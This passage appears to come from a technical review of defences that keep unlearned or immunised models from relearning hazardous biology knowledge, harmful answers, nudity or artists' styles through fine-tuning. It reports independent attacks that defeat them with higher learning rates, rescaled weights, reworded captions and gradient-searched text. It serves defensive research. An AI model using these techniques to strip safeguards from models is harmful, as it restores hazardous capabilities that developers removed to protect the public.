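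On Zephyr 7B, K-FADE cut biosecurity accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%, and general knowledge accuracy only from 58.4% to 57.2%. McKinney and colleagues then fine-tuned this model, and versions unlearned with RMU and another method, ELM, for 200 steps on general encyclopaedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the hazardous text. None of the three methods was robust. Encyclopaedia articles alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original biosecurity scores. K-FADE resisted those articles best but failed against the biology papers. The study did not test TAR, so its results are not direct evidence about defences that simulate fine-tuning in advance.

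To restore the unlearning, the provider stores the difference between the weights before and after the original edit and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Reapplying the stored update takes one addition per weight and no further training. It lowered biosecurity accuracy again even in models that had been trained on the hazardous text, and K-FADE's stored update worked better than those from RMU and ELM. The comparison covers only hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't show how much of the user's newly trained skill survives the addition.

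Reapplying the update can protect a fine-tuning service, because the provider controls the final weights, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the update out. McKinney and colleagues therefore do not offer K-FADE as a defence for open-weight models.

### What carries over to image models

Reapplying an edit probably transfers best to image models. Alam and colleagues restored much of the safety of unlearned image models by repeating the whole erasure after fine-tuning, whereas K-FADE adds back a stored update. Such an update can also be added to any image model that keeps its architecture, though some models' updates may interfere with fine-tuning more than others.

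The tests of TAR also give reasons to distrust short or uniform tests of image defences. In some runs, changing only the order of the examples broke TAR. Image models also learn from shuffled data, and diffusion training adds random noise, so a single run may be even less representative.

Multiple-choice questions have a known guessing rate, so it was clear that TAR's model scored worse than chance after the attack. A nudity detector has no such baseline, so a low score alone can't be used to tell whether the model is broken. Developers of image defences therefore need to measure picture quality after an attack as well as before it. However, a picture shows directly whether forbidden content has returned, whereas a WMDP score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

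The same failure rate can also have different consequences for images and for specialised knowledge. If an image model produces nudity in 5% of its pictures, a user can generate 100 and pick out the successes at a glance. Someone who gets 100 conflicting answers to a technical question may not know which one is right. Partial suppression could therefore be more useful for specialised knowledge, as long as the attacker can't easily check the answers.

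The return of unlearned knowledge in language models is clearer evidence of hidden content than the return of a visual style in image models. Two hundred steps of fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles could hardly teach a model enough biology to regain its original score, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. A painter's style may return partly because related pictures teach it again, so the language results don't establish that every revived style or object was hidden in the same way.

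Size complicates the comparison further. Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net has fewer than one billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama 3 8B, which is small by current standards. ResAlign can compute products with the Hessian on a single data-centre GPU, while TAR needed eight GPUs even with the identity shortcut. Tamper resistance showed no clear relation to size among the eleven models in TamperTest. But the largest had only eight billion parameters and the models differed in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence of how these defences would perform on the largest open-weight models.

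## Defences that do not rehearse an attack

Simulated fine-tuning makes defences such as Meta-Unlearning, ResAlign and TAR slow to apply, and their protection tends to weaken when the real training differs from the simulation. Some developers try to avoid both problems by erasing content along different directions in the network, or by making the harmful task slow to learn by gradient descent. Others keep the content out of a new model from the start.

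### Projected Gradient Unlearning

Aladawi and colleagues adapted Projected Gradient Unlearning (PGU), originally a method for image classifiers, to diffusion models. Their version adds a short round of training after a concept has been erased, to make the erasure harder to undo. The developer first chooses "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these included ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs.

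The first phase finds the main directions of each layer's inputs when the model processes the retain concepts. The developer runs the model on prompts for these concepts and records the inputs $r_i$ to each layer. The developer then combines each layer's inputs into a matrix $C=\sum_i r_ir_i^\top$, whose eigenvectors are the main directions, and keeps enough of the leading eigenvectors to account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total. These eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix $M$, and $P=MM^\top$ projects any input onto the space they span.

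The second phase consists of 100 training steps. Models erased with ESD continue with ESD's loss, while models erased with UCE or Receler train on the retain prompts with the ordinary denoising loss. Before each step, the developer removes part of each layer's gradient $G$:

$$G\leftarrow G\,(I-P).$$

A layer with weights $W$ turns the input $r$ into $Wr$. If $r$ lies within the kept directions, then $(I-P)r=0$ and the step leaves $Wr$ unchanged. Aladawi and colleagues conclude that hardening exactly preserves the model's outputs on retained concepts. With $\gamma=0.7$, however, the kept directions account for only 70% of the total, so most real inputs have a part outside them that hardening can affect.

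They compared PGU with Meta-Unlearning by applying each to ESD-u models and then fine-tuning in ten stages, on data progressively less related to the erased concept:

| | ESD-u alone | With PGU | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style: stage of revival | 6 | none | 7 |
| Van Gogh's style: highest recognition | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf ball: stage of revival | 1 | 4 | none |
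| Golf ball: highest recognition | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Time to apply | – | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Graphics memory | – | about 12 GB | more than 40 GB |

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference between the style and object results to how the network stores each concept. They argue that a style can return in more ways than a simulated attack covers, whereas an object can return in fewer, more predictable ways. This may be right, but they tested one style and one object, using only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is too little to establish it.

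The two defended models are also closer on Van Gogh than the result suggests. Revival requires a recognition rate of at least 30%, and one model peaked above that threshold and the other below it, less than seven points apart. The gap for golf balls is wider, but nearly all of those scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests that some tests may have used as few as 20 pictures.

PGU's results in the table are also the best from several settings. With the recommended default of $\gamma=0.7$, golf balls returned at stage 3. When the retain concepts were other sports balls, golf balls returned at stage 2, even with the best $\gamma$. PGU did not delay their return at any setting when applied to ESD-x instead of ESD-u. Even so, six minutes of training on a consumer graphics card is little computation for the delay it does achieve.

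### Can later training undo the hardening?

Aladawi and colleagues state that, after PGU, later fine-tuning "cannot undo the achieved erasure". The return of golf balls at stage 4 contradicts this. So does the algorithm, which projects the developer's gradients during those 100 steps but does not change the gradients of anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and a higher output makes the picture look more like a golf ball. Pearls, a retain concept, produce the input $(1,0)$, and golf balls produce $(0.8,0.6)$. After erasure, the output for golf balls is 0. Hardening can change only the second weight, because the projection removes the first component of the gradient. Lowering that weight by 1 does not change the output for pearls but reduces the output for golf balls to −0.6.

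Now a user fine-tunes on pictures that also produce the input $(1,0)$. The gradient changes only the first weight, and increasing that weight by 1 raises the output for golf balls to 0.2, compared with 0.8 without hardening. The second weight has not moved, so the training has not reversed any of the hardening, but the output for golf balls has still started to recover.

PGU can plausibly delay revival but not prevent it. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could also project its customers' gradients. Aladawi and colleagues sometimes explain their results as if later updates were projected too, but their algorithm includes no such step. If their tests did include it, the results would apply to a fine-tuning service but not to an open-weight model.

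PGU may help simply because it gives ESD another 100 steps of erasure. There is no control that runs the same 100 steps without projection. At $\gamma=0.3$, the weakest projection tested, Van Gogh's style returned at stage 8 instead of stage 6, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training. At 0.5 and 0.7 the style did not return, which suggests that the projection also helps, but at 0.9 it returned at stage 8 again.

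### Unlearning through minor components

Work on language models gives better evidence that the direction of an unlearning update affects how well it withstands fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B on text it was supposed to forget. A few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and fine-tuning on part of the forgotten material often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes along the many minor components were more durable.

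Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, predicts how much of the change along component $k$ an attacker reverses in $T$ steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant component would reverse only 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. According to the formula this is only a delay, since an attack 100 times as long would catch up. Xiao and colleagues argue that it would not catch up in practice, because the gradients along minor components differ from example to example and average out.

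Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the mean activation and the leading components before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss acts on what remains. The paper that introduced MCU combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. It also tested CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the unlearning gradient before each update. CIR therefore works much like PGU, and like PGU it constrains only the developer's own updates.

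To test durability, they divided the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible, unlearned both, fine-tuned the model on the larger part and asked it questions about the smaller one. Correct answers after this attack are unlikely to come from the attacker's data, so they are good evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

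| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| With MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
| With CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

MCU had little effect by itself. CIR provided most of the durability, and adding MCU improved on it by a few points. The choice of directions seems to matter, because removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after the attack, no better than CIR alone.

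The combined method kept general-knowledge accuracy within 0.6 points of the original 65.1%, a much smaller loss than TAR's. The attacks on the two defences differed, so their accuracies after an attack are not comparable. But the small loss suggests that an unlearned model can gain some resistance without losing much ability.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights where the forget loss stays low under any small change. Fan and colleagues applied it to the unlearning of language models in 2025. At each step, the developer finds the worst change $\delta$ to the weights within a small radius $\rho$ and reduces the loss there:

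$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta),\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|u\|.$$

Here $u$ is the gradient of the forget loss, as in the earlier analysis of revival. A fine-tuning step of size $\tau$ along a gradient $g$ can raise the forget loss by at most about $\tau\|g\|\|u\|$, so shrinking $u$ should help regardless of the user's data. This is a kind of rehearsal, but it simulates the worst small movement within a radius rather than a training run, and real fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond that radius.

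Sharpness-aware training has had a small benefit in practice. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned several unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous biology text. They counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of biosecurity questions correctly. One unlearning method, NPO, trains a model to give hazardous text a lower probability than the original model did. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the NPO model passed 60% after 66 steps without sharpness-aware training and after 73 with it. At $10^{-6}$, neither version reached 60% within 510 steps, but accuracy rose to 50.6% without sharpness-aware training and 45.6% with it.

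Xiao and colleagues likewise found inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability. These results fit Guo and colleagues' finding that sharpness-aware training protected a model's refusals early in fine-tuning but protected them less as the amount of data grew.

### Making the harmful task badly conditioned

Another approach is to leave the harmful task learnable in principle but very slow to learn. Gradient descent is slow when a loss curves much more steeply in one direction than in another, because the steep direction limits the step size. Take the loss

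$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(100x^2+y^2),$$

which has curvatures of 100 and 1. A step size above 0.02 would make $x$ overshoot by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, $x$ reaches zero at once, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvatures were 10 and 1, a step size of 0.1 would get there in 44 steps. If both were 1, a single step of size 1 would do. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, written $\kappa$.

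*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, CONDNUM, on this principle. The method assumes that the attacker keeps the network's feature extractor fixed and trains only a final linear layer on the harmful task. For a linear extractor $\theta$ and squared-error loss, the curvature matrix of the attacker's loss is $H=\theta^\top K\theta$, where $K$ summarises how the input data vary. CONDNUM trains the extractor to raise the condition number of $H$ for the harmful task and lower it for the original task, while preserving accuracy on the original task.

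An extractor can make the harmful task harder without doing the same to the original task only if the two tasks' data vary in different ways. Suppose the original data have variances of 1 and 0.01 in two directions, and the harmful data have a variance of 1 in both. An extractor that multiplies the second direction by 10 gives the original task curvatures of 1 and 1, which makes it easier, and the harmful task curvatures of 1 and 100, which makes it harder. If both datasets had the same variances, any extractor would affect the two tasks equally.

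Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough, one of their two conditioning terms raises the harmful task's condition number and the other lowers the original task's. The proof treats the terms separately, but training combines them. On a ResNet-18 image classifier, immunisation against recognising car models multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 2.4 and the original task's by 0.7, and accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, the factors were 7.9 and 0.3, and accuracy on the original task rose by one point.

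A worse condition number does not necessarily reduce the attacker's performance by much. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, starting from $x=y=1$, the loss falls from 50.5 to 0.49 in the first step. The next several hundred steps matter only if something important lies in the shallow direction. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues with settings close to CONDNUM's originals, immunisation lowered the attacker's average accuracy from 28.3% to 22.7% on car models and from 75.2% to 71.2% on flowers. An optimiser such as Adam can also partly correct the bad conditioning.

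*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) extends the idea to language models and focuses on plateaus, regions where the loss is so flat that gradients give little guidance. Its stated limits are similar to those of rehearsed defences: the protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs from the examples used in immunisation, and stronger fine-tuning can still damage safety.

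Rosati and colleagues doubt that flat regions help much, because an attacker can take larger steps across them. Their method, SpecDef, increases the curvature instead. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor such as 10,000 and adds neighbouring layers that cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but training becomes unstable.

The products $1\times1$ and $1000\times0.001$ are equal. Suppose training should raise the product to 2, with half the squared error as the loss. With a step size of 0.01, one step moves the first pair to a product of about 1.02 and the second to about 10,000. A step size of $10^{-6}$ would take the second pair almost exactly to 2 in one step, so high curvature alone doesn't stop an attacker who can take tiny steps. SpecDef relies on raising the curvature until the necessary steps are too small to have any effect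 in the computer's arithmetic. If the scaling factor is too small, fine-tuning can become faster.

With a large enough factor, SpecDef outlasted the older defences under standard fine-tuning. An unlearned Llama model protected with SpecDef broke down within about ten fine-tuning steps at every learning rate tested. In another test, ESD was used to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion, which was then fine-tuned on nudity. With SpecDef, the model produced nudity in none of 205 test images, compared with about 62 with IMMA and 119 without a defence. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a success, so the attacked model may no longer have drawn anything useful.

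They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by adding layers, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The attacker can also merge SpecDef's extra layers with their neighbours. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse but not against determined attackers. SpecDef also slows training on every task, including harmless ones, whereas CONDNUM tries to slow only harmful training.

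### CLAMP and shrinking updates

*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAMP, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning that lasts thousands of steps. CLAMP trains the model so that each harmful update is smaller than the one before. It does simulate an attacker, but only for a short time, and uses theory to extend the protection to longer attacks.

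If every update is at most $q$ times as long as the previous one, with $q<1$, and the first has length $d$, the total movement can't exceed

$$d+qd+q^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-q}.$$

With $d=0.1$ and $q=0.9$, the weights never move further than 1, however long the attack lasts. A few simulated steps can therefore give a bound that holds for any number of steps.

Shrinking updates alone do not protect a model, because successful training also slows as it nears a good solution. In the earlier example where the user's data pulled a single weight from 0 towards 10, each update was also 0.9 times the previous one. The first had length 1, so the total movement was 10, enough to reach the target. CLAMP has to make the updates become negligible *before* the model learns the harmful task. A larger learning rate can lengthen the first update or stop the updates from shrinking, and either way the original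 bound no longer applies.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested CLAMP and IMMA on five artists' styles, using the kind of attack each defence was designed to resist. Compared with a model without immunisation, CLAMP reduced the resemblance between the fine-tuned model's pictures and the artist's style by 29.5% on average, and IMMA reduced it by 20.0%. CLAMP's reduction ranged from 18% for Van Gogh to 40% for Tyler Edlin. Much of the resemblance remained, and both defences weakened when the attacker changed the data or the learning rate.

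### Filtering the training data

All these methods start from a model that has already learned the content. If a developer removes the content from the training data instead, harmless fine-tuning should have nothing hidden to bring back, as with the control classifier of Siddiqui and colleagues. An attacker with suitable data can still teach the model the content, but has to supply all of it.

Rosati and colleagues included one such language model, DeepIgnorance, whose developers had filtered its training data, in their fine-tuning tests. The table shows how many steps of training on hazardous biology text each model needed to exceed 60% accuracy.

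| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Steps at $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 48.2% | 20 | 10 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 27.5% | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 66 |
| DeepIgnorance, strong filter | 40.8% | not within 510 | 126 |

The filtered model resisted fine-tuning for the most steps at both learning rates, even though it started with higher accuracy than any unlearned model. At the higher rate, it lasted about twice as many steps as TAR, the only model in the table whose defence simulates fine-tuning.

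The comparison is not entirely fair, because DeepIgnorance has a different base model from the others, and that model hardly learns at learning rates below $10^{-5}$. The table doesn't include a version of the same model trained on unfiltered data, which would show how much of the resistance comes from the filter. DeepIgnorance's starting accuracy of 40.8% suggests that the filter missed some relevant text, or that the model could infer some answers from ordinary biology.

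Filters for image models can also be incomplete, as Stable Diffusion 2.0's was. Training that model took more than 100,000 times as many GPU-hours as applying ResAlign. A filter can only remove what its developers thought of before training, so acting on an artist's complaint after release would mean retraining the model.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation replaces a model's weights without requiring a clean version of its original training data. The developer applies unlearning to the old model, then trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate its outputs. Because the new network doesn't inherit the old weights, knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed should not carry over unless it shows in the outputs. This worked in the small logic networks of Kodama and colleagues, where the erased clause never returned.

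Those networks had two layers and perfectly clean data, and an image generator would be a much harder case. If the unlearned model still draws nudity for some prompts, a new network trained on its outputs can learn to draw it too. Imitating a large model across everything it can draw also takes far more computation than editing it. The developer can save some of this computation by starting the new network from the old weights, but those weights may still contain the hidden knowledge.

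The extra cost depends on what the developer was already going to do. A company about to train a new model pays extra only to sort the data or, if it was already planning to distil a larger model into a smaller one, to run unlearning on the teacher. Rebuilding an existing model costs so much more than hardening it that ResAlign or PGU may be the only affordable choice, even if the protection is weaker.

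## Independent tests against attackers the defender did not rehearse

Almost all the evidence for hardening methods comes from the teams that developed them, and these teams often tested attacks similar to the ones they had rehearsed. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published tests of IMMA, MIMA, CLAMP and CONDNUM against attacks that differed slightly from the rehearsed ones. Protection fell in almost every test, and some immunised models relearned the blocked content better than models without immunisation. Chris Thomas is an author of both this study and the CLAMP paper, so the tests of CLAMP are not fully independent, though their results are unfavourable to it.

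Li, Wang and colleagues set three requirements for an immunised model. It must still do its original task well, a benign user must be able to adapt it to unrelated tasks, and an attacker must be unable to turn it into a useful harmful model through any feasible fine-tuning. Their experiments test the third requirement, which is strict because a single feasible attack that works is enough to violate it.

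### Changing one thing at a time

The study describes an attacker by three components: the harmful data, the training settings and the weights from which training starts. In the matched attack, all three are as the defence's developers assumed. Each main experiment changes only one component, so that the researchers can trace any loss of protection to that change.

In the image-generator tests, the harmful skill is imitating a painter's style with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers tested IMMA and CLAMP on Vincent van Gogh, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng, Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan, and MIMA on four groups of two or three painters. The matched attacker trains a small LoRA on 20 generated pictures whose captions name the painter. Other attackers use pictures from a different generator, captions that describe the style without the name, or pictures with tiny changes to the pixels. Others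 keep the matched attacker's data but raise the learning rate, or start from rescaled weights that give the same outputs as the released weights but respond differently to training.

The main measure is the similarity gap ratio (SGR), which Zheng and Yeh introduced with IMMA:

$$\text{SGR}=100\times\frac{U_{\text{original}}-U_{\text{immunised}}}{U_{\text{original}}}.$$

$U$ is a model's performance on the harmful task after fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuned original produces pictures with a similarity of 0.60 to reference pictures in the painter's style, and the fine-tuned immunised model reaches 0.48. The SGR is then 20. A negative score means the immunised model learned the style better than the original did. Unrelated pictures also have some similarity to each other, so even a perfect defence would score well below 100.

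The table gives average scores over the five painters, or over the four groups for MIMA. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not test.

| Attack | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| Pictures from another generator | 13.3 | 21.3 | – |
| Captions without the painter's name | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| Random pixel changes | 16.3 | 26.3 | – |
| Pixel changes calculated from the model | 12.6 | 23.5 | – |
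| New pictures, new captions and calculated pixel changes | 6.2 | 15.5 | – |
| Learning rate three times higher | 6.8 | 20.6 | 4.3 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 | −5.3 |
| Rescaled weights, stronger version | 8.1 | 9.6 | – |

With IMMA and CLAMP, higher learning rates raised the immunised model's similarity by between 0.038 and 0.209, but changed the original model's by only −0.024 to +0.002. The lower SGR therefore reflects a more effective attack on the immunised model. Rescaled weights and calculated pixel changes also helped the attacker mainly with the immunised model. The study does not give the two models' scores separately for new pictures or captions with IMMA and CLAMP, so a lower SGR in those tests could mean that the attack worked badly on both models.

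CLAMP kept much of its protection for some painters. For McKernan, it scored 37.2 in the matched attack and 31.9 when the attacker changed the pictures, captions and pixels together. For Edlin, it scored 40.1 in the matched attack and lost less than four points when the attacker removed the name from the captions, but a tenfold higher learning rate cut the score to 6.7, with a standard deviation of 11.9 between runs. IMMA did much worse for McKernan, where the combined changes lowered its score from 23.6 to −1.5. Testing these defences on only one painter could therefore give a misleading picture of how well they work.

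### Classifiers and language models

The classification tests cover CONDNUM and CLAMP. The attacker trains only a final layer to recognise car models (Stanford Cars), dishes (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102) or vehicles in internet photographs (VMMRdb-196). The table shows the SGR in the matched attack and then with pixel changes calculated from the released model.

| Dataset | CONDNUM | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
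| Stanford Cars | 20.99 → −2.25 | 38.05 → 16.95 |
| Food-101 | 4.65 → 2.53 | 5.15 → 2.95 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.61 → −1.43 | 20.58 → 4.78 |

On VMMRdb-196, the same kind of change reduced CLAMP's score to −8.80, while CONDNUM kept most of its protection, with its score falling from 35.58 to 26.55. CONDNUM's high score on this dataset reflects a difference between two poor classifiers. After 50 epochs of the matched attack, the original model recognised 14.7% of the vehicles and the immunised one 10.8%.

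CONDNUM also lost protection on all four datasets when the attacker replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which can partly correct bad conditioning. The score on VMMRdb-196 fell to 10.09.

In another test, Li, Wang and colleagues changed the defender's data instead of the attack. In the matched setup, the developer uses CONDNUM to immunise the model with the same photographs that the attacker later uses, but a real developer would rarely have them. When the developer used synthetic pictures generated from the class names instead, the SGR fell from 20.99 to 6.71 on Stanford Cars, from 35.58 to 6.45 on VMMRdb-196 and from 5.61 to −4.98 on Flowers-102. This may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use the method, because the attacker did nothing differently.

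The study tested CLAMP on three small language models with one to three billion parameters. After matched fine-tuning on 238 harmful requests and answers, the immunised models gave harmful answers to 0.56% to 4.81% of new requests. When the attacker added text that a gradient-guided search had chosen for each model, the rate rose to 59.84% to 82.34%. The added text also made fine-tuning more effective on the original models, so part of the increase comes from a stronger attack. But CLAMP's advantage over the original models largely disappeared.

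### Overfitting to the simulated attacker

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting. A method that simulates an attack during training rewards any weight change that disrupts the simulated attack, even if the change works only because of an incidental detail, such as a caption's wording.

For example, let the embedding of a painter's name be $(1,0)$ and that of a description of the style be $(0.2,0.98)$. Suppose immunisation changes the model's response to any caption by 10 times the first component of the caption's embedding. The response to the name then changes by 10, but the response to the description changes by only 2. A developer who tests only with the name would therefore overestimate the defence against an attacker who uses the description.

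The weights of the immunised models show a similar pattern. In the cross-attention layers, immunisation amplified the protected painter's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other painters' names by a factor of 11 to 15, and random directions hardly at all.

Tests that closely resemble the rehearsal can't detect this. Zheng and Yeh attacked IMMA's protection of painters' styles with new pictures, but these came from the same generator as the rehearsal pictures. Zheng and Yeh's published scores for the five painters in the later study average about 18, close to the 20.0 that Li, Wang and colleagues measured with the matched attack. The original result therefore holds up, but it covers only a narrow range of attackers.

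Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the effect of the learning rate. If it were the whole problem, rehearsing the attacker's actual rate should help. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this with a rate three times the usual one, and the average scores were slightly worse than without the adjustment, at 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP. A higher rate moves the weights further in the same number of steps, so the defence may only have been delaying an attack that would also have succeeded at the usual rate with longer training.

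The researchers also immunised models with five captions per painter instead of one, but this did not improve protection against captions that left out the painter's name. All five captions included the name, so this was a weak test of whether more varied rehearsal helps.

### What the changes cost an attacker

Developers can reasonably reply that some protection transfers to methods they did not rehearse. Zheng and Yeh show pictures in which IMMA, after rehearsing DreamBooth, also resists Textual Inversion, which trains only the embedding of a new word. They show the reverse too, but give no scores for either case. Even when IMMA rehearsed DreamBooth and the attacker also used it, the immunised model learned two of ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, better than the original model did. ResAlign gives stronger evidence of transfer, since it held up against two fine-tuning methods it had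 not rehearsed.

A defence that only makes attacks take more effort can also be useful. Qi and colleagues compare this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

But most of the changes that weakened immunisation took the attacker almost no extra effort. Training at a higher learning rate needs no more pictures, epochs or computation. A new caption takes a minute to write, and another public generator can supply the pictures. Rescaling the weights is a single calculation. Only the calculated changes to pixels and text need much extra computation, especially the search for text, which considered about 128,000 candidates for each model. The attacker must also find a change that works, but both higher learning rates lowered the score for every painter with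 both IMMA and CLAMP. Qi and colleagues found that attacks on TAR succeeded more reliably with a standard training library and a gentler start to training, which are ordinary choices in fine-tuning.

CLAMP's protection of McKernan's style is a partial exception, since none of the tested changes brought its score below 16.9. Even there, the SGR doesn't measure how much more training an attacker would need, because it compares models after the same amount of training. A model that is 20% worse after 50 epochs might catch up after 60, or it might never catch up. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test longer training, so their results don't settle CLAMP's central claim that it can withstand thousands of steps.

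To measure the effect of longer training on language models, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four open-weight models. They ran the same harmful fine-tuning for 3,375 steps at three learning rates and tested each model at 21 points. All 72 runs with a defence ended with a more harmful model than the released one. The average rise in harmfulness was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the smallest was 0.022, so the defences failed less completely than the count of 72 suggests.

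The timing of the rise in harmfulness is better evidence of how much training an attack needs. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first of three passes through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 on the model Zephyr, but general ability at release was much lower, at 0.425 compared with 0.664 without the defence. Each run used a single random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

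### How far the results reach Meta-Unlearning and ResAlign

Li, Wang and colleagues tested neither Meta-Unlearning nor ResAlign, so their results apply to these methods only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for Meta-Unlearning, which, like IMMA, simulates malicious training with a fixed procedure. A higher learning rate or different captions would very likely weaken it. However, when Gao and colleagues attacked it with pictures from a different generator, the defended models still produced less nudity than the undefended ones.

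Meta-Unlearning also tries to make the attacked model lose related harmless abilities, which none of the four immunisation methods does. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, a language-model defence with a similar aim. It simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to fail at ordinary conversation. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, the attack raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered general ability only from 0.574 to 0.501, leaving a harmful model that was still usable.

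The analogy with ResAlign is weaker because ResAlign varies the fine-tuning it simulates, and its protection held at learning rates well above the simulated ones, although the user's data in that test were benign. Changing the captions may also matter less for nudity than for painters, because nudity has no single name that a defence could come to depend on.

Much of the study is irrelevant to people who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, because they don't rescale its weights or calculate pixel changes to their pictures. ResAlign's own results already give reason to doubt that it withstands deliberate attackers, because an attack with explicit pictures restored two thirds of the original inappropriate rate. Nobody has published a test of ResAlign with rescaled weights or calculated pixel changes.

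### What a convincing evaluation would include

The developer should state which data, captions, training settings and starting weights the defence assumes, then change each one separately before combining them, because combined changes don't always make the strongest attack. For Edlin's style with IMMA, new captions alone left a score of 9.0, while the combined changes left 12.9. At least some of the attacks should come from people who know how the defence works but didn't help design it.

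Every attack also needs to run on an undefended model, with absolute scores reported for both models, because otherwise a failed attack can look like a successful defence. If an attacker calculates changes from the model's gradients, random changes of the same size should serve as a control. For image generators, people should also judge the results. In Zheng and Yeh's survey, all 30 respondents found the pictures made without IMMA closer to the painter's style, so even an SGR of about 20 can correspond to a visible difference. Li, Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate their pictures, so it is unclear how visible the difference would be at a score of 5 or 10.

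Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness and general ability against the amount of training to show when a defended model catches up with an undefended one. For deliberate misuse, the plot should show the attacker's most successful run over several random seeds. For accidental revival, the average and the frequency of bad runs are more useful.

The developer can then limit the claim to what the tests cover. For ResAlign, a claim about ordinary users might be that the inappropriate rate stays below 0.1 after 500 steps of training on harmless pictures with any of several common tools. A claim about attackers would need to specify the attacker's budget, such as 2,000 explicit pictures and a day on one graphics card, and include results from an outside team free to use it however it liked.

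## Can a model resist malicious adaptation and still accept legitimate adaptation?

A model that could learn nothing new would withstand every fine-tuning attack, but users couldn't adapt it for legitimate purposes, such as making pictures of their own dog. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore require that benign users can still adapt an immunised model to unrelated tasks. It is much less clear that a defence can also allow legitimate adaptation to related tasks, such as training a model that has unlearned nudity on a swimwear catalogue, or one that has unlearned Van Gogh's style on other Post-Impressionists.

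Fine-tuning moves the weights along a gradient that depends on the pictures, the captions and the training settings, not on the user's intent. Gao and colleagues attribute revival partly to harmless concepts the model keeps, such as "skin", which make nudity easier to relearn. A user who teaches the model more about skin for a good reason follows some of the same gradient as an attacker.

### What it costs to block a shared direction

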